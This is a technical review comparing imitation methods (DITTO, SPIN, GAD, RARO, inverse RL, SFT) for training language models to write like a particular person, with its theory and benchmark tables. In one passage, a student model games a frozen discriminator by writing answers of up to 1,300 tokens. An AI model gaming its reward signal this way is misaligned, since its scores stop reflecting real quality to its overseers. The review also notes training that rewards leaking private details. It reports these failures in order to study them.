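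In an example from Ma and colleagues, the source of the demonstrations writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model does the opposite. The best score for A is log 16, or 2.77, higher than for B. With β at 1, SPIN's next model multiplies its 20% for A by 4 and its 80% for B by ¼, and matches the source in one round. The ratio of the source's probability to the model's is then 1 for both replies, so all scores are equal and the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, the loss from guessing.

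As with DITTO's learned reward, neither probability in the ratio measures quality. A misspelling that appears in one in five of the person's emails and one in a thousand of the model's adds log 200, or 5.3, to an email's score. If the person and the model both answer the landlord's question 95% of the time, answering it adds nothing. Unusual brevity also gets a high score, whether the person was being concise or was in a hurry. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) makes the same distinction for GAIL, which learns a measure of similarity to the expert instead of the reward that the expert supposedly optimised.

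Two examples printed by Chen and colleagues show a model picking up this kind of detail. The prompts ask about Southampton and Horsham. The starting model capitalises both names, but they are in lower case in the target answers and in all the answers from SPIN-trained models. Like the targets, the SPIN-trained models' answers also open by disclaiming access to current data. But the last Horsham answer then forecasts growth of 2.3% a year and attributes the figure to a PwC report, while the target gives no figures. These examples show that a model can adopt the targets' typing habits and stock phrases without their caution about facts, though two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

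Those targets were UltraChat dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human writing. SPIN was therefore learning to produce text that is hard to distinguish from another language model's. DITTO's user study has a milder version of the same problem. Participants could start from GPT-4 drafts, so some of what distinguishes their demonstrations from Mistral's replies may be GPT-4's style.

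For someone who wants emails that pass as their own, recognisability may still be the right target. They complained that the model wrote well enough but sounded like nobody in particular, and training it on a general measure of quality could make that worse. Friends and colleagues also recognise a writer by habits, many of which the writer never chose. A person who doesn't want their typos copied can correct the seven emails before training.

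Private facts are harder to fix. If an email names the landlord and the prompt doesn't, the name is strong evidence that the person wrote the email, because the model could only have guessed it. Training then rewards the model for supplying details that its prompt doesn't contain.

### Recent methods with a separate discriminator

Since 2025, researchers have returned to GAIL's two networks, mostly to copy a stronger model rather than a person. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They could see its text but not its probabilities, as is also true when imitating a human writer. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), uses the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts as demonstrations.

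GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. It trains with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GAD samples eight replies per prompt. Both networks warm up for one epoch, using SFT for the student, and then train against each other for two more.

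GPT-4o graded the results against reference answers it had written itself, with 50 meaning equal quality. For the student with 14 billion parameters, the scores and average lengths in tokens were:

| | Chat prompts: score | Length | Dolly prompts: score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
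| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

SFT on the teacher's text is the standard baseline for this task, according to *SODA* (2026). GAD beat SFT by 1.5 points on the chat prompts and by 2.2 on Dolly, a set of instructions that the training data did not include. On Dolly, SFT left the student worse than before. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two students and three other judges, and found that GAD's average lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

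But SFT matched the teacher more closely. Its answers averaged within 3% of the teacher's length on both sets of prompts, while GAD's were 33% longer on the chat prompts and 77% longer on Dolly. The SFT student also shared more short word sequences with the teacher. On the chat prompts, all five GAD students wrote longer answers than both the teacher and their own starting models, although Ye and colleagues suggest that GAD preserves the student's original lengths. A perfect discriminator would have penalised the extra length. In this experiment the game produced answers that GPT-4o preferred, but stopped before the student matched the teacher.

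A student may also be unable to match its teacher. Ye and colleagues simulated this with a teacher whose output distribution had several peaks and a student whose distribution could have only one. SFT spread the student's probability over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a peak it could match. A model that imitated a person this way could write convincingly, but in only some of the ways that person writes.

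The experiments also show that the two networks are hard to keep in balance. When Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator once and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Continuing to train the discriminator prevented this. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the chat prompts, slightly below SFT's 49.2. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a larger discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

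Another weakness is that the density ratio changes every time the student does. To address this, Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, but still trained the student only on its newest replies. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with GAD. In a run they tracked closely, the discriminator's accuracy on new replies fell below chance once, compared with six times for GAD.

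### One model in both roles

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shares weights between the two players, as SPIN does, but gives them separate roles. Its method, RARO, prompts the same model to act either as a policy, which answers questions, or as a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's, reasoning in words, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly, the policy earns one for fooling the critic, and a tie earns a partial reward. GRPO trains both roles together.

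Cai and colleagues tested RARO on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, on the DeepMath mathematics problems and on poetry, where GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's. One of their baselines, iterative DPO, is close to SPIN. It starts from an SFT model and runs three rounds of training, using the expert's answer to each question as the preferred reply and one sampled reply as the rejected one.

| | Countdown accuracy (1.5B model) | DeepMath accuracy (7B) | Wins against expert poems (7B) |
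|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The SPIN-like baseline did no better than SFT on any of these three measures, although with a 3-billion-parameter model it won against 6.6% of expert poems, compared with 2.3% for SFT. RARO's lead may not come from the discriminator alone, because RARO also trains the model to reason before answering and SFT on bare answers doesn't. The critic's reasoning matters too, since removing it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.9%.

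Sharing weights between the policy and critic did not seem to reduce accuracy. With separate networks, accuracy was 39.4%, which differs from the shared-weight figure by about the margin of error on each. If SPIN's single network is a handicap, the more likely reason is that its discriminator has to be a log ratio of the model's own probabilities.

RARO also supports the relativistic design. When the critic had to judge answers one at a time, accuracy fell to 36.9%. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in GAD, where replacing the pairwise loss with ordinary classification lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score on the chat prompts by a point. Cai and colleagues explain that as the policy nears the expert, a critic with nothing to compare an answer against can only guess, so its rewards become noise.

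RARO's game did not end with the model matching the expert on poetry either. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's only a quarter of the time, and the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training.

Cai and colleagues derive their game from maximum likelihood. They look for the reward r_φ whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, gives the expert's answers the highest probability. The gradient of that log-likelihood is

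$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\phi\, r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

where π is the best policy for the current reward. Following it raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers that of the policy's, which is how a discriminator trains. RARO's pairwise critic and its ties depart from this derivation, but the basic game is a way of maximising likelihood. Cai and colleagues take this route because their model reasons before it answers, and computing the probability of an expert's answer would mean summing over every possible line of reasoning. DITTO and SPIN train on responses with no hidden reasoning, so they can compute the probability of each demonstration directly.

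## The case that it adds little to maximum likelihood

If RARO's basic game maximises likelihood, DITTO and SPIN may do so too. Generating samples would then be a slower way to get a model that SFT can produce without generating any text.

### The samples contain nothing new about the person

Once the person has handed over the seven emails, the model's replies depend only on the prompts, the model's weights and the random numbers used in sampling. The emails affect the replies only by changing the weights. A stranger with the emails and a copy of the starting model could therefore generate the same 280 comparisons without knowing anything else about the person. The labels add no information either, because they are determined by who wrote each text.

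By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Swamy and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where fitting a reward model to people's preferences can only lose information and sampling from the policy cannot create any. The argument applies even more directly to DITTO, because its user doesn't compare pairs of texts as people did in the procedure they studied.

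SFT and SPIN also share an ideal destination: with unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, both end at the person's distribution.

### When the sampled replies cancel out

Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified SPIN. They replace the logistic loss with a linear one, so every pair has the same weight, and draw each negative from the current policy. Apart from a constant factor, the expected gradient is

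$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y^E \sim \pi_E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^E \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The expectation over demonstrations is the SFT gradient. The expectation over the model's own replies is always zero, because the probabilities of all replies sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

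Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the person's email and a generic reply, and the policy writes the email 30% of the time. An SFT step raises the email's log-odds by 0.7 times the learning rate. In simplified SPIN, 70% of the pairs compare the email with the generic reply, and each raises the log-odds by 1 times the learning rate. The other 30% pair the email with itself and change nothing. The average increase is therefore the same as in SFT, and sampling only adds noise.

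This result holds regardless of the model's flexibility or the number of demonstrations, but it requires the linear loss and fresh samples. SPIN uses a logistic loss and a frozen opponent, but the equivalence still holds at the start of every round. The policy and its opponent are then the same model, so every pair has a σ factor of 0.5 and the expected gradient is β/2 times the SFT gradient. If a round of SPIN leaves the model unchanged, both gradients must be zero, so SFT would leave it unchanged too. DITTO's first update also matches SFT's direction on average, provided its reference is the model after SFT.

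After the first update, the weights differ. A reply gets a larger weight if its implicit reward is high compared with the email's, so training lowers its probability more than that of other replies. The sampled terms no longer cancel, so the negatives start to affect how the model changes.

### Why reinforcement learning still wins in practice

Swamy and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct training on the same preferences, as in DPO, give the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-probabilities. If training uses a reference model, the language model must also be able to represent the best policies. The result holds for any number of comparisons. DITTO meets the condition on rewards because its policy defines its reward, but its comparisons change during training.

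The theory failed its first test. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on human preferences. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

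Redundant data does not seem to explain the gap between online and offline training. It could in principle make the solution easier to find, as extra numbers in a Sudoku help the solver even when the original clues already determine the answer. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by adding prompts with summaries labelled by the reward model, the win rate barely changed. The variety of the preference data seems to explain at most part of the gap. When all the summaries in that data came from the SFT model, online training that started from that model did only about as well as offline DPO, but a round of online training after offline DPO still raised the win rate. Both versions used the same kind of regularisation, so that did not explain the gap either.

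The explanation they could not refute is that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did. The explanation also predicts that the online advantage will shrink when judging is as hard as writing. The advantage fell to about one point for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L is as hard as writing because it requires knowing the human-written summary, which could then be copied.

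This account gives little support to DITTO and SPIN, because neither has a separate reward model that could learn a simpler rule. When Swamy and colleagues restricted the reward to a sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, it predicted held-out preferences less accurately. Accuracy fell further when they measured the reward relative to a reference model, as DPO does. They explain that a score for each token must account for everything that could follow it, so learning such a score is as hard as learning to generate text.

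A separate discriminator, like those in GAD and RARO, could benefit from the gap between judging and writing, which would fit RARO's lead over its SPIN-like baseline. Swamy and colleagues list SPIN among the methods that outperform SFT, but their explanation doesn't account for its gains. Their evidence also comes from one task, and their online version sampled only once, before training.

### What the learner could gain by asking

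Foster and colleagues consider a learner with more help than DITTO has, one that can query the expert as DAgger does. Their starting point is that SFT is maximum likelihood over whole responses. Suppose the expert's policy is one of a finite set Π of candidates, and the learner has n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the SFT policy then satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat{\pi}, \pi_E) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

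where D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over responses. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no response in common. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 4R times this distance, where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the response doesn't appear in either bound.

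They then construct problems in which no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert and knows exactly how each action changes the situation. A language model has that knowledge, because each action adds a token to the text. The limit also applies to a learner that samples from itself but never queries the expert, because it has fewer options.

A person could write the same email in several ways. When an expert's responses vary like this, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the error then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Letting the learner query the expert doesn't remove this limit.

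These limits describe the worst case and assume that the expert is one of the candidate policies. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. But a person's writing habits may not correspond to any setting of Mistral's weights, and Foster and colleagues leave open how much more useful interaction is in that case.

They also construct cases in which interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a simple second move can correct any mistake. DAgger can skip learning the first move and learn the correction from a few queries. An offline learner needs more demonstrations the more complex the first move is. DITTO doesn't get DAgger's advantage, because nobody tells it how to correct its replies.

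The bound is also too loose to be useful for seven emails. With δ at 0.05, it falls below the maximum distance of 2 only if Π has at most 54 members, and a language model can represent far more than 54 writers. The theory therefore shows only that no other method could do much better than SFT in the worst case, not that SFT would do well here.

Foster and colleagues' results also show that two methods can learn different amounts from the same data. The usual guarantee for behaviour cloning, based on the number of wrong actions, is worse than their guarantee for the logarithmic loss by a factor equal to the number of steps, which is 150 for a 150-token email. Both losses do equally well if the learner reproduces every demonstrated action exactly, but the guarantee based on counting errors is much less robust to small imperfections in training. The data processing inequality limits the best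 possible learner. SFT on a handful of emails may fall well short of that limit, so another loss could do better without new information.

### The reward already inside SFT

DITTO's derivation presents learning a reward as an advance on copying the demonstrations. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT already learns one. Let s_t be the text so far and a_t the next token. The model gives each possible token a score Q(s_t, a_t), called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities through

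$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s_t, a)}.$$

Inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, reads Q as the value of adding a token, including whatever reward may follow. The reward of the token itself is then Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}). Training raises the total reward of the demonstrated response relative to V(s₀), the value of starting from the prompt. When these terms are added up along a response, with V set to zero at the end, the result is

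$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises. The equivalence holds when later tokens count as much as earlier ones and nothing penalises large rewards.

Li and colleagues then use this reward to train the model further. A token's log-probability is never positive, so using it directly as the reward would favour short answers. They instead reward each token by

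$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a \mid s),$$

where π_half is a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. Tokens that became more likely in the second half of training get a positive reward. In one printed example, they changed an overtime multiplier in a correct answer from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward for the wrong digit was low. The model writes new answers to the training prompts, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, raises the probability of tokens followed by high total reward.

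Li and colleagues trained four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations. The extra stage improved on SFT across four instruction-following benchmarks, and they report that it matched or beat other methods that learn from demonstrations, including SPIN. The gain required no new information from the expert, but it didn't come from getting closer to the maximum-likelihood solution either. The reward favours whatever changed during the second half of SFT, so training on it pushes the model further in the same direction. That can improve general answers without making them more like a particular writer's. They also prove that the reward is at least as stable as the policy, but the proof assumes a penalty on the reward that their equivalence with SFT leaves out.

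Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put such a penalty back. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

where s′ is the text after adding the token and γ sets how much later tokens count. Since V(s) + log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a), the squared term is the token's implied reward, and λ controls how strongly training discourages large ones. With λ at zero, the loss is SFT. Adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the SFT loss, but it does change V and therefore the penalty, which links the logits at each position to those at the next.

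This version of inverse reinforcement learning needs only the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested it on summarisation, translation and maths problems, and report modest gains over SFT along with more varied output. Adding the model's own samples when training a small model on maths problems barely improved accuracy but made the answers considerably more varied. Generating the samples took 443 milliseconds per batch, more than twice the 196 milliseconds needed for an update. These results support the sceptics' doubts about sampling, but they also show that plain likelihood can be improved on.

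The model's own samples were more useful for the learned reward. With some of them in the training data, the rewards for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.64 with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with −0.05 for rewards taken from plain SFT. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the samples were important for consistent correlations across tasks. The near-zero correlation for SFT also suggests that Li and colleagues' subtraction of a half-trained checkpoint matters, though the two groups used different models and measures.

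### Covering every style or settling on one

Losses with the same ideal solution can produce different models when the model can't reach that solution. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) explains this through the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward divergence, KL(π_E‖π), which averages over the person's texts and becomes large if the model gives any of them a very low probability. This pushes the model to cover everything the person writes. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_E), averages over the model's own texts and becomes large if the model writes things the person wouldn't. Minimising it favours a model that concentrates on what it can imitate well.

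The person's probabilities are unknown, so minimising the reverse divergence requires a discriminator to estimate the ratio of the person's density to the model's on the model's samples. Training then raises the average log of this ratio over the model's samples. This objective is printed with the sign reversed in Sun's notes, which he describes as preliminary.

Suppose the person has two styles. Brisk emails open with "Hi" and close with "cheers", while formal ones open with "Dear" and close with "Yours sincerely". Each style makes up 49% of the person's emails, and each of the two ways of mixing them makes up 1%. The model's only limitation is that it chooses the greeting and the sign-off independently.

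| | Brisk | Formal | Mixed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Model with lowest forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Model with lowest reverse KL | 95.3% | under 0.1% | 4.7% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

Maximum likelihood matches the frequency of each greeting and each sign-off, so the model uses each half the time. Because it can't match the sign-off to the greeting, half its emails mix the styles. Minimizing the reverse divergence gives a model that writes "Hi" and "cheers" 97.6% of the time each. A model that favors the formal style just as strongly does equally well, so the style the model ends up with depends on where training starts.

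The samples reveal an error that the demonstrations alone don't show. Mixtures are 25 times as common in the likelihood-trained model's emails as in the person's. A discriminator that looks at the whole email would score a mixture at log(0.01/0.25) = −3.2 and a consistent email at log(0.49/0.25) = 0.7. These scores depend on the model's output as well as the person's, and sampling is the practical way to get them when there are too many possible emails to list.

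SPIN would not correct this error, even though it trains on the same samples. Its discriminator consists of the model's own log-probabilities, so in this example it can score the greeting and the sign-off only separately. The likelihood-trained model produces each exactly as often as it appears in the person's emails, so the discriminator can't tell the samples from the emails, and SPIN leaves the model unchanged. To make the model concentrate on one style, a discriminator must be able to detect combinations that the policy can't produce reliably. GAD has a separate discriminator, which may be why it settled on a single peak in Ye and colleagues' simulation.

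A real language model can easily match a greeting to a sign-off, but it may have similar trouble with subtler combinations, such as a joke that works only after a particular complaint. Whether mixing styles is worse than losing one depends on what the person wants the model for. If they send its drafts unread, an email that starts "Hi" and ends "Yours sincerely" could embarrass them. If they write to both friends and lawyers, a model that has lost one of their styles may be worse than one that sometimes mixes them.

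## Does it beat plain fine-tuning, and can it beat the writer?

The theory allows DITTO and SPIN to beat SFT, because a run of SFT may not learn everything it could from the demonstrations. The evidence that they do comes mainly from the two 2024 papers that introduced them. Shaikh and colleagues tested whether a model trained with DITTO writes text that resembles a particular author's, while Chen and colleagues tested whether SPIN improves a model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

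### Twenty authors and a GPT-4 judge

Shaikh and colleagues took ten authors from each of two collections used in authorship attribution, which means working out who wrote a text. CMCC contains students' emails and blog posts on topics such as marijuana laws and the Catholic Church, and CCAT contains news articles. They trained the models on seven texts per author, which left two or three for testing.

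The judge, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, read a held-out text by the author and two generated texts, then picked the generated text that seemed more likely to be the author's. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured the first text. Every method except the two GPT-4 baselines used Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Method | Win rate, CMCC | Win rate, CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
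| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Mistral with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral with the task alone | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9% | 19.4% |

Each figure is a method's average win rate against the other six, so each column averages 50%. DITTO's 71.7% is therefore its average against all six methods, not its win rate against SFT alone. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these averages gives DITTO an estimated win rate against SFT of about 64% on CMCC and 62% on CCAT.

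In the table, DITTO leads SPIN by 20.2 points on average. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but its results section gives 9.3. DITTO's leads were statistically significant except the one over GPT-4 with examples on CMCC.

DITTO scored higher than SFT for 18 of the 20 authors, tied for one and scored lower for one. Its lead varied a lot on CMCC, where SFT's scores ranged from 18.1% to 86.1% and DITTO's from 58.3% to 81.9%. SFT did very badly for two of the CMCC authors, who account for more than half of DITTO's lead there. For the other eight, the average lead is about 8.5 points, almost the same as on CCAT. Part of DITTO's advantage is therefore that it rarely fails badly. This is useful to someone who has seven emails and can't know in advance whether SFT will work for them, but a more careful SFT run might also close some of the gap.

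SPIN scored below SFT on both collections, so using the model's own samples as negatives is evidently not enough to beat SFT when there are only seven texts. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that SPIN's design suits much larger datasets.

Another experiment applied SFT to the base version of Mistral, which had no instruction training. DITTO beat that model about 90% of the time, but DITTO had a better starting point as well as a different loss. The result mainly shows that seven texts are too few to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like someone.

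Shaikh and colleagues tested the GPT-4 judge on 950 pairs of texts, one by the right CMCC author and one by a different author. It chose correctly 81.8% of the time. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so they would make DITTO's lead look smaller than it is. A systematic bias would be more worrying, and GPT-4 may favour text that reads like its own. But in a second check, it chose the human author's text over GPT-4's unaided output 98.8% of the time.

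Even a perfect judge of this kind would measure only how closely the text resembles the author's writing. The comparisons train the model to produce text characteristic of the author, so the benchmark measures what the loss directly encourages, not whether the author would like the result.

### Sixteen people choosing between emails

Shaikh and colleagues measured preference directly in a user study with 16 people recruited on Twitter, many of them PhD students who knew how to prompt language models. Each participant chose four email tasks. For two of the tasks, they wrote two demonstrations per task, with GPT-4 drafts available as a starting point. For each of the other two, used as the test, they saw one email from each of five methods and chose the better email in all ten pairs, without knowing which method had produced which.

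| Method | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 88 | 68.8% |
| SFT | 71 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 66 | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 60 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 35 | 27.3% |

The win counts follow from the percentages and the 320 comparisons in the design. DITTO's 13.3-point lead over SFT is similar to its lead on the author benchmark, so the advantage doesn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge or on asking about resemblance. Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO was significantly better than every other method.

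The sample is still small, with only 32 comparisons between any two methods. Even if those 32 choices were independent, the win rate of one method over the other would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. They weren't quite independent, because each participant made two of them and each email appeared in four comparisons. Participants also saw only one email per method for each task, so an unusually good or bad email could affect several results.

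Another experiment compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels. One person wrote four emails as demonstrations, two announcing a lab ice cream social and two cancelling a seminar. They also labelled 500 pairs of replies sampled from Mistral. DITTO trained on the four emails, while DPO trained on up to 500 of the pairs.

When the pairs came from the original Mistral, 500 labels produced no improvement over DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues explain that none of the sampled replies was close to what the person wanted, so choosing the better of two gave little information about the target. When they first ran SFT on the demonstrations and sampled the pairs from that model, the labels helped, but matching DITTO took more than 500.

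They conclude that demonstrations are at least ten times as sample-efficient as preference labels. One person's results, with 20 pairs of outputs for each win rate, can't establish a general ratio. Writing an email also takes longer than choosing between two, so a count of examples overstates the saving in effort. The experiment makes a good case for collecting demonstrations, but it doesn't help decide whether to train on them with DITTO or SFT, because both use the same four emails.

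### SPIN's gains on general benchmarks

Chen and colleagues used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages a model's scores on six tests. GSM8K tests school maths, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects. The other three mostly test commonsense reasoning and basic science.

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
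| Starting model, after SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Another epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

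The starting model had already trained on about 200,000 dialogues selected from the UltraChat collection. Another pass of SFT over them lowered its average score by 0.91 points, while four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the prompts raised it by 5.02. In a separate run of three SFT epochs on Mistral, the second and third epochs added less than a point. So SPIN produced gains from the data that repeated SFT did not. SPIN took about 36 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, including the time to generate samples.

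Almost 80% of SPIN's total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and its scores on MMLU and one other test fell slightly. The DPO model started from the same checkpoint but trained on GPT-4's preferences, and it also gained most on those two tests. This similarity suggests that some of SPIN's improvement comes from training against weak answers in general, rather than from matching UltraChat more closely.

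SPIN's theory predicts that the model's answers will become indistinguishable from the demonstrations. The leaderboard can't test this, because it measures how good the answers are, not how closely they match the training data. A model could get better at maths while moving away from the demonstrations, or still be bad at maths after matching them perfectly. SPIN's average on MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers, rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three rounds, but MT-Bench also measures quality.

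OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues used to train SPIN, so although Chen and colleagues present it as a route to human-level performance, their results show a 7-billion-parameter model learning from another model's output. The results also don't measure how well SPIN copies one person's style from a few texts. The only direct test of that here is the author benchmark, where SPIN lost to SFT.

### Prompting stronger models

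Two later papers reran DITTO as a baseline. Both still used it with Mistral 7B and compared it mostly with prompting larger or newer models.

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced TICL, a method that puts the comparisons into a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt starts with an author's texts. The model answers one of the training prompts, then explains how the style of its answer differs from the author's. Unless the model judges its answer to be as good as the author's, TICL adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt and repeats the process. Cho also co-authored the DITTO paper, so this was not a fully independent rerun.

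The experiment used the same two collections but kept only the ten authors in each whose writing its judge, GPT-4o, could identify most reliably. The judge was given five of an author's training texts and picked the candidate closer to them in style. For the selected authors, it correctly distinguished the author's text from someone else's about 97% of the time.

| Method | Against DITTO, CMCC | Against DITTO, CCAT | Against the author, CMCC | Against the author, CCAT |
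|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO (Mistral 7B) | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o with TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with examples | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

On news articles, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt beat DITTO about three times out of four, whereas in the 2024 benchmark DITTO had scored far above GPT-4 with examples. A better model may explain the reversal, but the prompt, the choice of authors and the judge also changed, and GPT-4o was judging its own writing. Claude's results on CCAT need particular caution because Claude beat DITTO 54% of the time without seeing any of the author's texts, which made Cho and colleagues suspect that the articles were in its training data.

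TICL did poorly with Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the examples that the prompt labelled as bad. So TICL isn't a substitute for DITTO on a small model. With Claude on CMCC, though, adding explanations and the model's own failed attempts to the prompt raised the win rate against the author from 43.5% to 54.5%, with no new text from the author.

A second rerun of DITTO appears in *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025). Its method infers traits such as informal greetings or frequent statistics from an author's texts and instructs a model to write accordingly. A judge compared the result with ten samples from DITTO. When GPT-4 did the writing, HyPerAlign won 97.3% of comparisons on CMCC and 55.3% on CCAT.

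Gârbacea and Tan's most useful comparison kept Mistral 7B as the writer and gave it traits inferred by a 70-billion-parameter model. With those traits, Mistral beat DITTO 67.0% of the time on CMCC and 66.8% on CCAT. But the judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored the texts against the same list of traits that Mistral had followed. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge this problem and also ran a version in which the judge read the author's texts instead.

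One example uses the ice cream emails from the experiment with 500 preference pairs and asks for a Thanksgiving invitation. The prompted model wrote a long, joke-filled email that repeated the line "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone", which made sense only in the original. The email also included a wish that the message found everyone in good health. DITTO's invitation was shorter and plainer. A judge working from a list of traits such as slang, humour and exclamation marks would choose the prompted version, but the person being imitated might find it a caricature.

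These papers give someone with access to a strong model a good reason to try prompting it before fine-tuning a small one, but they don't compare DITTO's loss with SFT's. Cho and colleagues left SFT out because the DITTO paper had already reported that DITTO beat it, and Gârbacea and Tan used DITTO as their only fine-tuned baseline for this task. The evidence that DITTO beats SFT for individual authors therefore still comes from the original experiments with Mistral 7B.

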